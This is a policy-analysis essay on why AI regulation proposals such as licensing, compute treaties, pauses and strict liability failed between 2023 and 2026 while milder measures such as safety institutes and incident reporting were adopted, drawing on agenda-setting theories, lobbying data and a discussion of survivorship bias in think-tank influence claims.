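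Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. That is very little time to write a bill, so they had probably drafted it earlier. This would fit Kingdon's theory that solutions often exist before the problem that makes them popular.

Multiple streams also explains 2023 fairly well. Many politicians were worried about AI and willing to act, but the licensing proposals were unfinished. The Center for AI Policy did not release its detailed model bill until April 2024, five months before Newsom's veto. Biden could act in 2023 because he did not need a vote in Congress to require reports from developers. Still, unfinished drafting may not have been the main obstacle. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a precise bill in 2025, when the politics were worse, so they could presumably have written one in 2023 if they had wanted to.

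The advocacy coalition theory explains the companies' behaviour less well. Under the theory, major participants should keep their positions for about a decade, but OpenAI asked for AI licensing in 2023 and Altman called prior approval "disastrous" two years later. Sabatier's distinction between mature and new policy fields offers a defence. AI is a new field whose specialists have not worked together for long, so their alliances may not be stable yet. This defence is reasonable, but it means the theory predicts little about AI so far.

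Hawley and Blumenthal seem to better fit the theory that people give up details before principles. They stopped demanding a licence but kept mandatory testing. This explanation holds only if the licence was a detail, though, and their 2023 framework listed it first.

Punctuated equilibrium highlights the change in AI's image. At Altman's Senate hearing in May 2025, senators asked about competition with China. A year later, officials were treating two American models as potential hacking tools. But federal policy had no long period of stability to interrupt. It had moved towards control in 2023, away from it in 2025 and back in 2026. Baumgartner and Jones also expect a short burst to affect policy for decades, whereas the shutdown that followed Lutnick's letter lasted eighteen days. A licensing law that survived several changes of government would fit their theory much better.

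### Why an administration opposed to licensing controlled releases

The June letter is hard to explain with either Kingdon's or Sabatier's theory. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, so political conditions looked unfavorable to release control. The coalition that had rejected licensing was still in power.

The idea of venues explains this best. Under a licensing law, AI companies would need a regulator's permission to sell their products, which the administration disliked. But if foreigners can use a model to break into computers, the model is also a national-security problem, and export-control officials already deal with those. They could act by sending a letter instead of writing a new rule. The administration could therefore control releases without changing its mind about regulating the industry.

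Kingdon's theory helps explain the choice of instrument, because the letter, unlike a licence, was ready to use. On this account, the licensing plans of 2023 may have had little to do with the events of June 2026, even though the results were similar.

The explanation that national security made the difference could be wrong, and it would be much harder to defend if the administration had blocked a model over harm to children or lost jobs. The theories cannot explain why Lutnick acted in June when Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April, and the reported warning from a US company is a simpler explanation. The theories also explain little about the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. Theories about institutions and long-lasting groups are poorly suited to explaining a single letter that a few officials may have decided to send.

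### The effect of the midterm elections

After the midterms, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings, issue subpoenas and choose which bills to consider from January, but Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Sabatier would count a change in the governing coalition as an outside shock. The midterms may already have affected FRONTIER. In November Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without her Republican co-author, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

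House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, the caucus could have a proposal ready for the next incident.

But attention to AI can go to issues other than frontier safety. The NBC exit poll grouped AI with data centres, so some voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, but also data centres, surveillance and the industry's links with the White House. In November, a scandal at Nvidia strengthened a bipartisan push to restrict chip exports to China. Supporters of the restrictions had bill text ready and could add it to the annual defence bill, while SAFE was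 still a discussion draft. Kingdon described this kind of competition for attention.

A new congressional committee on AI would give supporters of release control another venue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over him as their leader on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

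State governments are another possible venue. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. While Congress debated, the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026).

### Studies of AI legislation

Researchers have tested these theories on AI laws only a few times. DeLeo and his co-authors found 334 articles that applied multiple streams between 2014 and 2022, but more than half concerned health or governance, and technology was one of many subjects that together made up the last 19 per cent.

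The most detailed study of the EU AI Act is Lake's master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), which uses advocacy coalition theory to analyse the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Lake started with 440 position papers and kept 326 after removing those in unsuitable languages or with too little content. A program compared each sentence with a list of rules for recognising beliefs, such as support for innovation or concern about rights, and gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. On average, only about 9 per cent of the sentences in a paper matched a rule.

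Some of the coding required judgement. If a company wrote that paperwork would harm innovation without making anyone more accountable, the sentence could belong under innovation or accountability. Lake put such sentences under proportionality and acknowledges that this choice is disputable.

He then sorted the papers into six groups according to the themes they emphasised. Companies and campaigners sometimes fell into the same group. In the group most concerned with rights, nonprofit organisations wrote about 43.5 per cent of the papers and businesses wrote roughly 14.5 per cent. This supports Sabatier's view that shared beliefs matter more than the type of organisation. However, the coalitions in Sabatier's theory also coordinate their work, and we cannot tell from similar position papers whether the organisations ever spoke to each other.

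Lake measured how closely each group's priorities matched the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the final Act. The match declined least for the group interested in technical governance and most for the groups interested in innovation and industry. Claims about rights lasted best when drafters could turn them into prohibitions or oversight duties. Lake concludes that writing enforceable law filters out broad values and economic strategies, whoever proposes them.

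That is plausible, but part of the result may come from comparing different kinds of document. A law has to describe regulators and procedures, whereas a White Paper can discuss the benefits of innovation at length. Lake acknowledges the difference and compares proportions of themes to allow for length, but that does not remove the problem. His data also omit what happened in between. ChatGPT appeared after the consultation, and in December 2023 negotiators relaxed many of the stricter rules they had planned for general-purpose models.

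Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith also examined what companies and other non-state groups wanted from the EU AI Act. Their preferences can show who disagreed, but explaining why one side got more of what it wanted requires evidence about the negotiations.

A conference paper co-written by Müller-Perron (2025) applies advocacy coalition theory to the United States in the Biden years. Using both predetermined categories and ones that emerged from the material, it identifies one coalition that favoured minimal regulation and another that favoured stricter controls. The paper concludes that the first coalition pushed policy towards limited regulation. The outcome is consistent with that conclusion, but Congress often fails to pass laws even without effective opposition, so weak regulation alone does not prove the coalition's influence.

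No published study appears to have applied any of the three theories to SB 1047. Two descriptions of the debate suggest it would be a useful test. The Carnegie Endowment found prominent supporters and opponents in industry, government and civil society. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes opinion as roughly split within large companies, among leading researchers and in both parties. These divisions could mean that coalitions formed around beliefs, as Sabatier would expect, or that stable coalitions had not yet formed. To find out, a researcher could code testimony and letters about SB 1047, then check whether the same people took the same sides over SB 53 and later federal bills.

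### What anyone could have predicted

The standard objection to Kingdon is that people recognise a policy window only afterwards. They infer that the window was open if Congress passed a law, and that it closed too soon if Congress did not. Sabatier's shocks and the bursts of punctuated equilibrium have a similar weakness, since people are tempted to look for a shock or burst whenever policy changes.

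Supporters of multiple streams accept much of this. DeLeo and colleagues cite an earlier review that found researchers used the same terms without agreeing on what they meant. Kingdon's followers have since begun to develop shared hypotheses and test them systematically. A fair test would measure public attention, the readiness of proposals and political support before anyone knew the result. Baumgartner and Jones's method of coding news coverage could help measure public attention.

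By that standard, some of what happened in 2026 was predictable a year earlier. After a serious scare, the government was likely to use powers it already had, because a new law would take longer. Members of Congress were likely to bring out bills they had already drafted, and the November election could change who ran the committees. But none of the theories could have predicted that the scare would involve Mythos, or that the first binding control would be an export letter to Anthropic. Someone relying on the advocacy coalition theory in 2025 might well have predicted that the Trump administration would not control model releases.

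The theories make some testable predictions for 2027. Sabatier's implies that no federal licensing law will pass while Trump and his allies remain united against one, so his signing the MONITOR Act without a break in that coalition would be evidence against the theory. On Kingdon's theory, a new incident should help the MONITOR Act, which is already a bill, more than Jayapal's charter plan, which is only a framework. Punctuated equilibrium suggests that release control will advance fastest where its sponsors can present it as a national security measure, and stall in committees that still see AI mainly as an industry to promote.

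## What separated the rejected ideas from the adopted ones

Governments rejected licences, treaties and strict liability for AI but adopted four milder ideas: national AI safety institutes, reporting duties based on training compute, incident reporting, and third-party testing of models. Five of the six strong proposals would have let someone stop a model's release, while none of the four milder ones does. This is the clearest difference between the two groups, but it can't fully explain why some ideas were adopted and others weren't, because Congress hasn't enacted the milder ones either.

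### Four ideas that governments adopted

Around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced national institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers still take part in the British and American tests voluntarily.

Biden's October 2023 executive order introduced reporting duties based on compute, and the EU and California later wrote their own into law. Trump rescinded the order, so the remaining US duties come from state law.

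The 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues included incident reporting in its licensing system. The EU, California, New York and Illinois now require incident reporting without requiring a licence.

Third-party testing appeared in the same white paper, and Altman asked for independent audits at his first Senate hearing. Most testing and auditing is still voluntary, including the audits promised in the White House Accord. Among the states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit.

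In 2023, people proposed reports, audits and licences, sometimes in the same document, so the authors' reputations cannot explain why governments chose reports and audits over licences.

| Idea | Who pays | New law needed? | Governments that must agree | Small, reversible trial? | Can it stop a product? | Leading developers | Outcome on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers and a regulator | Yes | One | Possible, for the largest models | Yes | OpenAI for it in 2023, against by 2025 | Not law; MONITOR Act pending |
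| International agency | Member governments | Yes, a treaty or charter | Many | Hard | Yes, in OpenAI's version | OpenAI asked for one in 2023 | Substituted by a UN panel and dialogue |
| Compute treaty | Governments and the AI industry | Yes, a treaty | At least the US and China | No | Yes | Amodei opposes a full pause | No treaty; a related US bill is pending |
| Conditional pause | The developer | No | None | Yes | Yes | 16 companies promised a version in 2024 | Anthropic adopted it, then dropped it |
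| Strict liability | Developers and insurers | Usually | One | Yes, in one US state | No | No clear common position | Not law for AI catastrophes; an EU rule on defective products applies from 9 December |
| Red lines | Developers and governments | Yes, a treaty | Many | One ban at a time | Yes | Some senior staff signed the call | No general agreement; the EU bans some uses |
| Safety institutes | Taxpayers | No | One | Yes | No | Cooperate voluntarily | Adopted in several countries |
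| Compute-based reporting | Developers | Not for Biden's order | One | Yes | No | Divided | Adopted in the EU and some US states; federal order rescinded |
| Incident reporting | Developers | Yes, to make it binding | One | Yes | No | Amodei has asked for it internationally | Adopted in the EU and at least three US states |
| Third-party testing | Developers or taxpayers | Not if voluntary | One or none | Yes | No | Many accept it voluntarily | Mostly voluntary; mandatory in Illinois |

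### Which features track adoption

In nine of the ten cases, an idea was rejected if it included the power to stop a product and adopted if it did not. Strict liability is the exception. The likely reason for the pattern is the size of the possible loss. A reporting duty takes some staff time, while a refused licence could stop a developer from using a model that cost a billion dollars to train, so developers have far more reason to fight licensing.

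California's SB 1047 and SB 53 provide better evidence for this than the table, because the state and the bill's author were the same. SB 53 kept incident reporting but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. However, it also dropped the audits, even though an audit cannot stop a release by itself.

The number of governments that must agree also matters. An idea that any American state can adopt has fifty chances. If each legislature had a 3 per cent chance of passing it and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 78 per cent. States don't decide independently, as New York's use of California's terms shows. A compute treaty has only one chance, because it needs both the United States and China to agree. This helps explain why the three international proposals failed, but not why licensing and strict liability did, since they had the same fifty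 chances as incident reporting.

Whether an idea needs a new law explains little by itself, since every state that adopted incident reporting had to pass one. The need for a law seems to matter more for measures that can stop a product. Opponents have the best chance of blocking or weakening these measures when they have to go through a legislature. Neither Anthropic's promise to pause nor Lutnick's export-control letter, which led to the withdrawal of two models, needed legislation. The EU's bans on social scoring and some kinds of manipulation are exceptions, because they prohibit products outright and went through a long legislative process. However, the bans are narrow, and frontier developers probably had little business to lose from them.

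The other columns are less useful for telling the two groups apart. Developers would bear much of the cost of ideas in both groups. Measures that are easy to reverse are easier to adopt, but Biden's order and Anthropic's promise were both later withdrawn. OpenAI supported a licence and an international agency in 2023, but neither was adopted.

Utah's HB 286 is harder to explain. It had the same compute threshold, revenue test and reporting deadline as California's SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast. It could not have stopped a release, yet it failed after the White House objected. Fiefia, its sponsor, plans to bring it back in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

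Congress is the largest exception. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded FRONTIER, relied mainly on the milder ideas and put CAISI in charge of oversight. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance* reports that many Democrats thought it took too much power from the states, while many Republicans and companies thought it left them too much. The dispute had little to do with whether the government could stop a product. So the milder ideas have succeeded mainly where a president, a state or the EU could adopt them without Congress.

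### Lobbying and campaign money

A simpler explanation is that AI companies paid to defeat the measures that threatened them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

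Much of this money came too late to explain the early failures. POGO puts the three companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Nvidia spent only $640,000 in 2024, the year of Newsom's veto. OpenAI's quarterly spending first passed $1 million in 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). But Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, so the industry already had plenty of lobbyists when the Senate was considering licences.

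The totals also combine companies that want different things. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, although an advocate of AI safety told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Campaign donors are divided too. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules, has received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter regulation and has received money from Amodei.

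Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of those races still uncalled. The difference is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

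Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Although the side that spent more lost, other legislators may have learned that writing an AI law can attract heavy spending against them.

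Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation, although the network had spent more than $2 million on advertising to support him in the race for governor of Florida. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

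This election money can't explain why licensing failed in 2023 or SB 1047 failed in 2024, because Leading the Future began in August 2025. The money may matter more from January. NDTV Profit points out that blocking or diluting a bill is much easier than passing one, since a bill must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so opponents can block a strong AI law as long as no more than three Republicans vote for it.

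Industry lobbying has had mixed results in the states. The trade association CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That same month, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law while Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Industry pressure plausibly explains part of that retreat, though the federal government also opposed the original law.

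### The moratorium on state AI laws

Congress did not pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 despite its industry backing, which suggests that industry money did not decide these disputes. The moratorium idea came from people who opposed nearly everything in the strong proposals. In May 2024 the R Street Institute, a free-market, limited-government think tank, published Adam Thierer's plan for a "learning period" during which Congress would block new AI regulators, licensing schemes, open-ended liability and conflicting state rules. His precedents included a 1998 law that limited taxes on internet access and a 2004 law that restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

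Thierer (2024) recommended the plan to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June, six days after it was published. He recommended it again in April 2025 in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), his comments to a House working group. The House approved a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill.

Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, credits Thierer with first suggesting the moratorium, but says the House version was much broader. As Lichfield reads it, Thierer's plan covered only rules on developers, while the House version would also have blocked most state rules on how people use AI, such as bans on deepfakes in political campaigns. This slightly overstates the difference, since by April 2025 Thierer also wanted to limit laws against AI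 discrimination. The House version was narrower in another respect, because it restrained only state and local governments, while Thierer's would have restrained federal regulators too.

The think-tank origin is well documented, but R Street's influence on the bill is less certain. The trade group TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, had separately suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The House could have taken the idea from either or both.

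Supporters of a 10-year freeze on state AI rules had most of the advantages that advocates of licensing lacked. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Two senior White House advisers praised the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to pass it, though the effort divided the industry, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*.

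But the moratorium would also have taken power from state officials, many of whom were Republicans. According to *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025), 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it. Senator Blackburn, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

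The idea had more support than the vote suggests. Even Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise collapsed. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote an opponent who said that just hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. As the defeated sponsor, he had a motive to say so, but the claim is not obviously wrong.

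Since the Senate rejected a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation, the administration has tried to achieve much of the same result through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, but Congress has still not passed a moratorium. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) calls the Senate's decision a "significant defeat" for the tech industry. The decision is good evidence that companies cannot simply buy the federal law they want, but weaker evidence that they cannot block a law they dislike, because blocking a law is easier.

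The moratorium also suggests a more general rule than the one about stopping products. An idea may fail when it would impose a large loss on a group well placed to block it. For licensing that group was developers, and for the moratorium it was state officials. This rule covers more cases but is harder to test, because after a defeat one can nearly always find a group that stood to lose.

### Changed minds, missing tests and bad timing

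Some proposals lost their best-known supporters. Altman turned against prior approval, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill without a licensing requirement. Anthropic's reversal was enough to end its proposal, since the company needed nobody's permission to keep its promise. Altman's came too late to have defeated the original licensing plan, because by then the senators had gone about 20 months without turning their framework into a licensing bill. Blackburn's reversal on the moratorium mattered more because she could offer an amendment the same night.

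Technical problems better explain why some proposals failed. Nobody had agreed on a test for granting a licence. Brookings' *The Problems with a Moratorium on Training Large AI Systems* argues that the US government lacked the people and technology to check whether developers were obeying a nationwide halt. The government would probably have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance. The 2025 draft treaty would partly address this by tracking chips, but governments would first have to build the tracking system.

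Technical readiness does not separate the rejected proposals from the adopted ones well. Third-party testing depends on the same immature evaluations as licensing, but governments adopted it. A mistaken test result matters less when it only leads to a worrying report than when it keeps a safe model off the market. Immature tests were also a reason to create AI safety institutes, which could work on improving them. Strict liability needs no test before release and faced no comparable technical obstacle, yet it failed.

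Timing helps explain when proposals appeared, as theories of policy windows suggest, but it explains less about which ones succeeded. The moratorium failed in July 2025, when conditions should have suited it, and SB 53 became law that September, when Washington was hostile to AI regulation. Licensing had a better opportunity in 2026, when a CNBC survey found that 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules. There was still no comprehensive federal law in early December, but the newly elected representatives do not take their seats until January, so the better timing has not been fully tested.

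### What ten cases cannot establish

The ten ideas were chosen by outcome, four because governments adopted them and six because they had failed, so the table cannot show how often strong proposals fail in general. A different selection could also change the pattern. If the moratorium were added as an eleventh case, for example, the power to stop a product would explain the outcome in nine of eleven cases.

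Some of these classifications are debatable too. Third-party testing counts as adopted here although most of it is voluntary, which is a more generous standard than the one for licensing. Testing would count as a failure if adoption required a binding duty in most of the places that considered it. If the comparison also stopped at the end of 2024, Anthropic's pause would become a success, and whether an idea included the power to stop a product would correctly predict the outcome for only seven of the ten.

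The table also cannot separate causes that occur together. The compute treaty would need new law and the agreement of rival governments, could stop products, and would be hard to reverse. Any one of these might have been enough to defeat it. Even if each of the table's six features had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and ten ideas can cover at most ten.

Removing the power to block a model may not be enough to get a proposal passed. Hawley and Blumenthal tried something close to this with their Risk Evaluation Act, which had not advanced by June 2026.

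## Survivorship bias in accounts of think-tank influence

A think tank that depends on donations has good reason to publicise the laws it helped to pass and say little about the proposals nobody took up. Anyone who uses such accounts to learn what makes a proposal succeed risks survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from a sample that leaves out the failures. The comparison of ten AI proposals at least included failures, but many claims about think-tank influence start from a success and look back for its causes.

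### Forty invented proposals

Suppose think tanks make 40 proposals for regulating AI and governments adopt four. Three of the four came from groups with close government contacts, but so did 27 of the 36 that failed, so proposals from well-connected groups were no more likely to be adopted than the rest. A think tank that looked only at the four successes might reasonably respond by hiring some former officials.

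| | Adopted | Failed | Total | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close contacts | 3 | 27 | 30 | 10 per cent |
| No close contacts | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 per cent |

Contacts made no difference. Three quarters of the successes had them only because three quarters of all the proposals did.

If only nine of the failures had come from well-connected groups, the adoption rate would be 25 per cent for those groups (3 of 12) and less than 4 per cent for the others (1 of 28). Someone who studied only the four successes could not tell which situation was real, because the successes are the same in both.

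Even a gap that large would not prove that contacts helped. Officials may prefer to meet groups whose ideas they already like, in which case the contacts partly result from the proposal's good prospects. With only four successes, one more or one fewer would also change the rates considerably.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists have made this mistake about much larger subjects. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examines the theory that developing countries grow faster if they repress organised labour. The theory's supporters had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly and kept their unions weak. Geddes compared labour repression with economic growth from 1960 to 1982 in a much larger group that included slow-growing countries. She scored repression from 1 (unions were free and strikes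 fairly common) to 4 (the government banned or controlled unions, or workers faced severe violence). Repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative.

Researchers can in effect select cases by outcome without looking at outcomes. A specialist might study East Asia because she knows it well, but the region grew much faster than most others, so choosing it has nearly the same effect as choosing countries for their growth. Among seven East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. A study of famous Washington think tanks has a similar problem, since some of them are probably famous because of their past successes.

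Geddes also tests Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help cause revolutions, which Skocpol had based mainly on France, Russia and China. Geddes found eight serious military defeats in Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol thought necessary, and a revolution followed only one of them within 20 years. A similar test for AI policy would count the scares that led to no government action as well as those that led to some, such as the reported danger from Anthropic's Mythos.

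Geddes accepts that studies of successes help show how something happened and suggest causes, but such studies cannot test those causes. *Insights and Pitfalls* says researchers should worry about selection bias even if they do not want to generalise beyond their own cases. A think tank that only wants to know why its own bill passed would therefore still learn something from comparing it with bills that failed.

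### How often policy changes at all

Most proposals in Congress fail, whatever their subject. Members introduced 19,316 measures in the Congress that ended in January 2025, according to Rogers (2025). Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip* reports that 274 became law, or about 1.4 per cent. Rogers gives a higher success rate, 3.3 per cent, because he counts everything that passed, including resolutions that do not become law. Both figures understate how often ideas succeed, since Congress can also enact a bill's contents as part of a larger bill. Still, failure was so common in that Congress that an AI bill's failure is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake.

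Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) provide a better base rate in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They chose Washington lobbyists at random, giving more weight to the most active organisations, and asked each lobbyist about the last issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues not selected by outcome. Only 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber, so a study of floor votes would have missed nearly half.

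The researchers followed each issue for about four years. Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* reports that lobbyists who wanted to change policy succeeded 40 per cent of the time. A Progressive Policy Institute commentary calls this rate astonishingly high, given how hard it is to do anything in Washington. Members of Congress introduced an average of nine bills on each issue, so even a successful campaign could leave several failed bills, which helps reconcile the rate with the figures for bills.

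Forty per cent is probably too optimistic for the strong AI proposals. All 98 issues concerned changes to an existing policy, some as small as a correction to a payment rule. Creating a new agency to license AI models is much harder than making changes of that kind.

The study also found that coalitions with more allies among committee chairs and senior agency officials were somewhat more likely to get what they wanted, but allies in the White House or the party leadership made no consistent difference. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side.

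### Who gets the credit

Think tanks and foundations made up only 6 per cent of the important participants from outside government in that study. Their influence is particularly hard to measure because they mostly offer ideas, which others can use without crediting the source.

In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, by the Canadian political scientist Donald Abelson, one think-tank director admits that measuring influence is "virtually impossible". But Abelson writes that directors often claim "enormous influence" when donors are listening, and support the claim with counts of press mentions, downloads and appearances before legislative committees. These numbers measure a think tank's outputs, and a widely quoted paper may still have no effect on outcomes, meaning the decisions policymakers make.

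Clark and Roodman (2013) divide the usual ways of measuring influence into quantitative metrics, qualitative assessments and expert rankings. Abelson is especially critical of a well-known annual ranking from the University of Pennsylvania, which he says is widely regarded as arbitrary. The think tanks at the top are usually the largest and richest, and they use their position to raise more money. A donor who relies on the ranking may therefore be rewarding a think tank for its earlier fundraising.

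According to On Think Tanks, David Frum, a former fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, answered "None" when asked for useful indicators of influence. That goes too far, since an official's emails or a dated draft can sometimes establish where a clause came from. But even a well-documented contribution is hard to separate from public opinion, the decision-maker's own plans and luck. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* gives the example of Brexit, which think tanks from across the political spectrum opposed without success. A think tank on the winning side of a vote may have had just as little effect on it.

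Shared credit makes the total number of policy successes look larger than it is. Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53, and each can fairly list the law among its achievements. A donor who added up their lists would count the law three times.

Some think tanks avoid talking about their impact because they fear looking like advocates, losing access to policymakers or claiming credit they cannot prove, according to the Hewlett Foundation, which has discussed the problem with think tanks. Groups that exaggerate their impact may therefore seem more influential than cautious ones that achieved more.

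### Accounts of influence over AI policy

The Center for AI Policy, the nonprofit behind the 2024 model bill on licensing, illustrates both of Abelson's answers. Its director, Green-Lowe, said in a public appeal that the center had been doing "extremely important work" and would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days. It did close, after two years, and its *AI Policy Weekly #77* attributed the closure to a lack of funding.

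A former employee was more cautious in a retrospective, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (AIS is AI safety), writing of the centre's impact that "we don't really know". This is compatible with Green-Lowe's account, because work can be important even if its effects are uncertain, but a donor would probably take a different impression from each.

The retrospective is unusually frank about the centre's mistakes. The centre hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two members of its founding team early. The author also reports that staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides, endorsed about a dozen bills and persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft legislation, including a change that gave a safety office more power.

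The author does not say how many proposed changes the offices rejected. Three acceptances would be impressive out of five attempts but much less so out of 60. The endorsements are also hard to interpret, since a group can endorse bills that were already likely to do well.

Another of the author's examples is a letter from Representative Tom Kean to AI executives, which echoed wording from a questionnaire the centre had given to candidates. The centre may well have influenced him, but Kean and the centre could also have taken the wording from someone else. A search for earlier uses of the phrase would help settle this.

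The author is a former employee who asks readers to donate to AI safety advocacy. This makes the claims of success less reliable but the admission of uncertainty more reliable, because the admission does not help the appeal. People familiar with the funders told the author that the centre's own shortcomings had put funders off more than any general opposition to advocacy had. This may be true, but it is also a convenient explanation for funders who refused to fund the centre. Their own evaluations would be better evidence than this second-hand account.

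Supporters of other campaigns have changed what counts as success. When AI companies ignored the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, supporters credited the call with starting a debate, but almost any famous proposal could meet that standard.

Journalists are more likely to record failures, though they have their own reasons for choosing a story. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) looked back at AI legislation that Congress had not passed by December 2024. The table compares it with three accounts by campaigners.

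| Account | What it claims | Failures it includes | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's appeal | The centre did important work and did it well | Its usual donors would not fund it | To raise money within 30 days |
| Former employee's retrospective | Three accepted edits, but unknown overall impact | Hiring mistakes and internal disagreements, but no count of rejected edits | To defend past work and attract donations to advocacy |
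| Global Call for AI Red Lines, on its own progress | Its workshops independently identified the same six risks | No mention of whether states gave the endorsement it wanted in February 2026 | To keep up support for the campaign |
| Axios | Congress fell short of high hopes for AI laws | Stalled bills | To tell readers a story about disappointment |

Critics may also exaggerate influence. According to the former employee, journalists had portrayed AI safety groups in Washington as naive or as a corrupt project of billionaires. A story about a billionaire's network is more alarming if the network is powerful, so journalists have little reason to mention meetings that had no effect. Critics of AI companies have a similar incentive to cite record lobbying budgets and leave out defeats such as the failed moratorium on state AI laws.

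### Failures that are famous, forgotten or unfinished

Adding a few well-known failures to the sample does not remove the bias, because they are not typical either. SB 1047 became famous because it passed both chambers of a large state's legislature and companies fought it publicly. Axios' review of failed proposals included the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on AI-generated pornography that the Senate had passed by unanimous consent. A researcher who studied only failures like these might conclude that proposals usually fail late, after a fight.

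Many proposals fail from neglect rather than opposition. In the study of 98 lobbying issues, 16 had only one side, often because potential opponents saw no need to resist a proposal that was making no progress. For example, a 1997 budget law accidentally left clinical social workers off a list of professions that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, pays separately for treating nursing-home patients. Their lobbyists asked Congress to correct the mistake and met little active opposition, but Congress had more pressing business and did not change the law.

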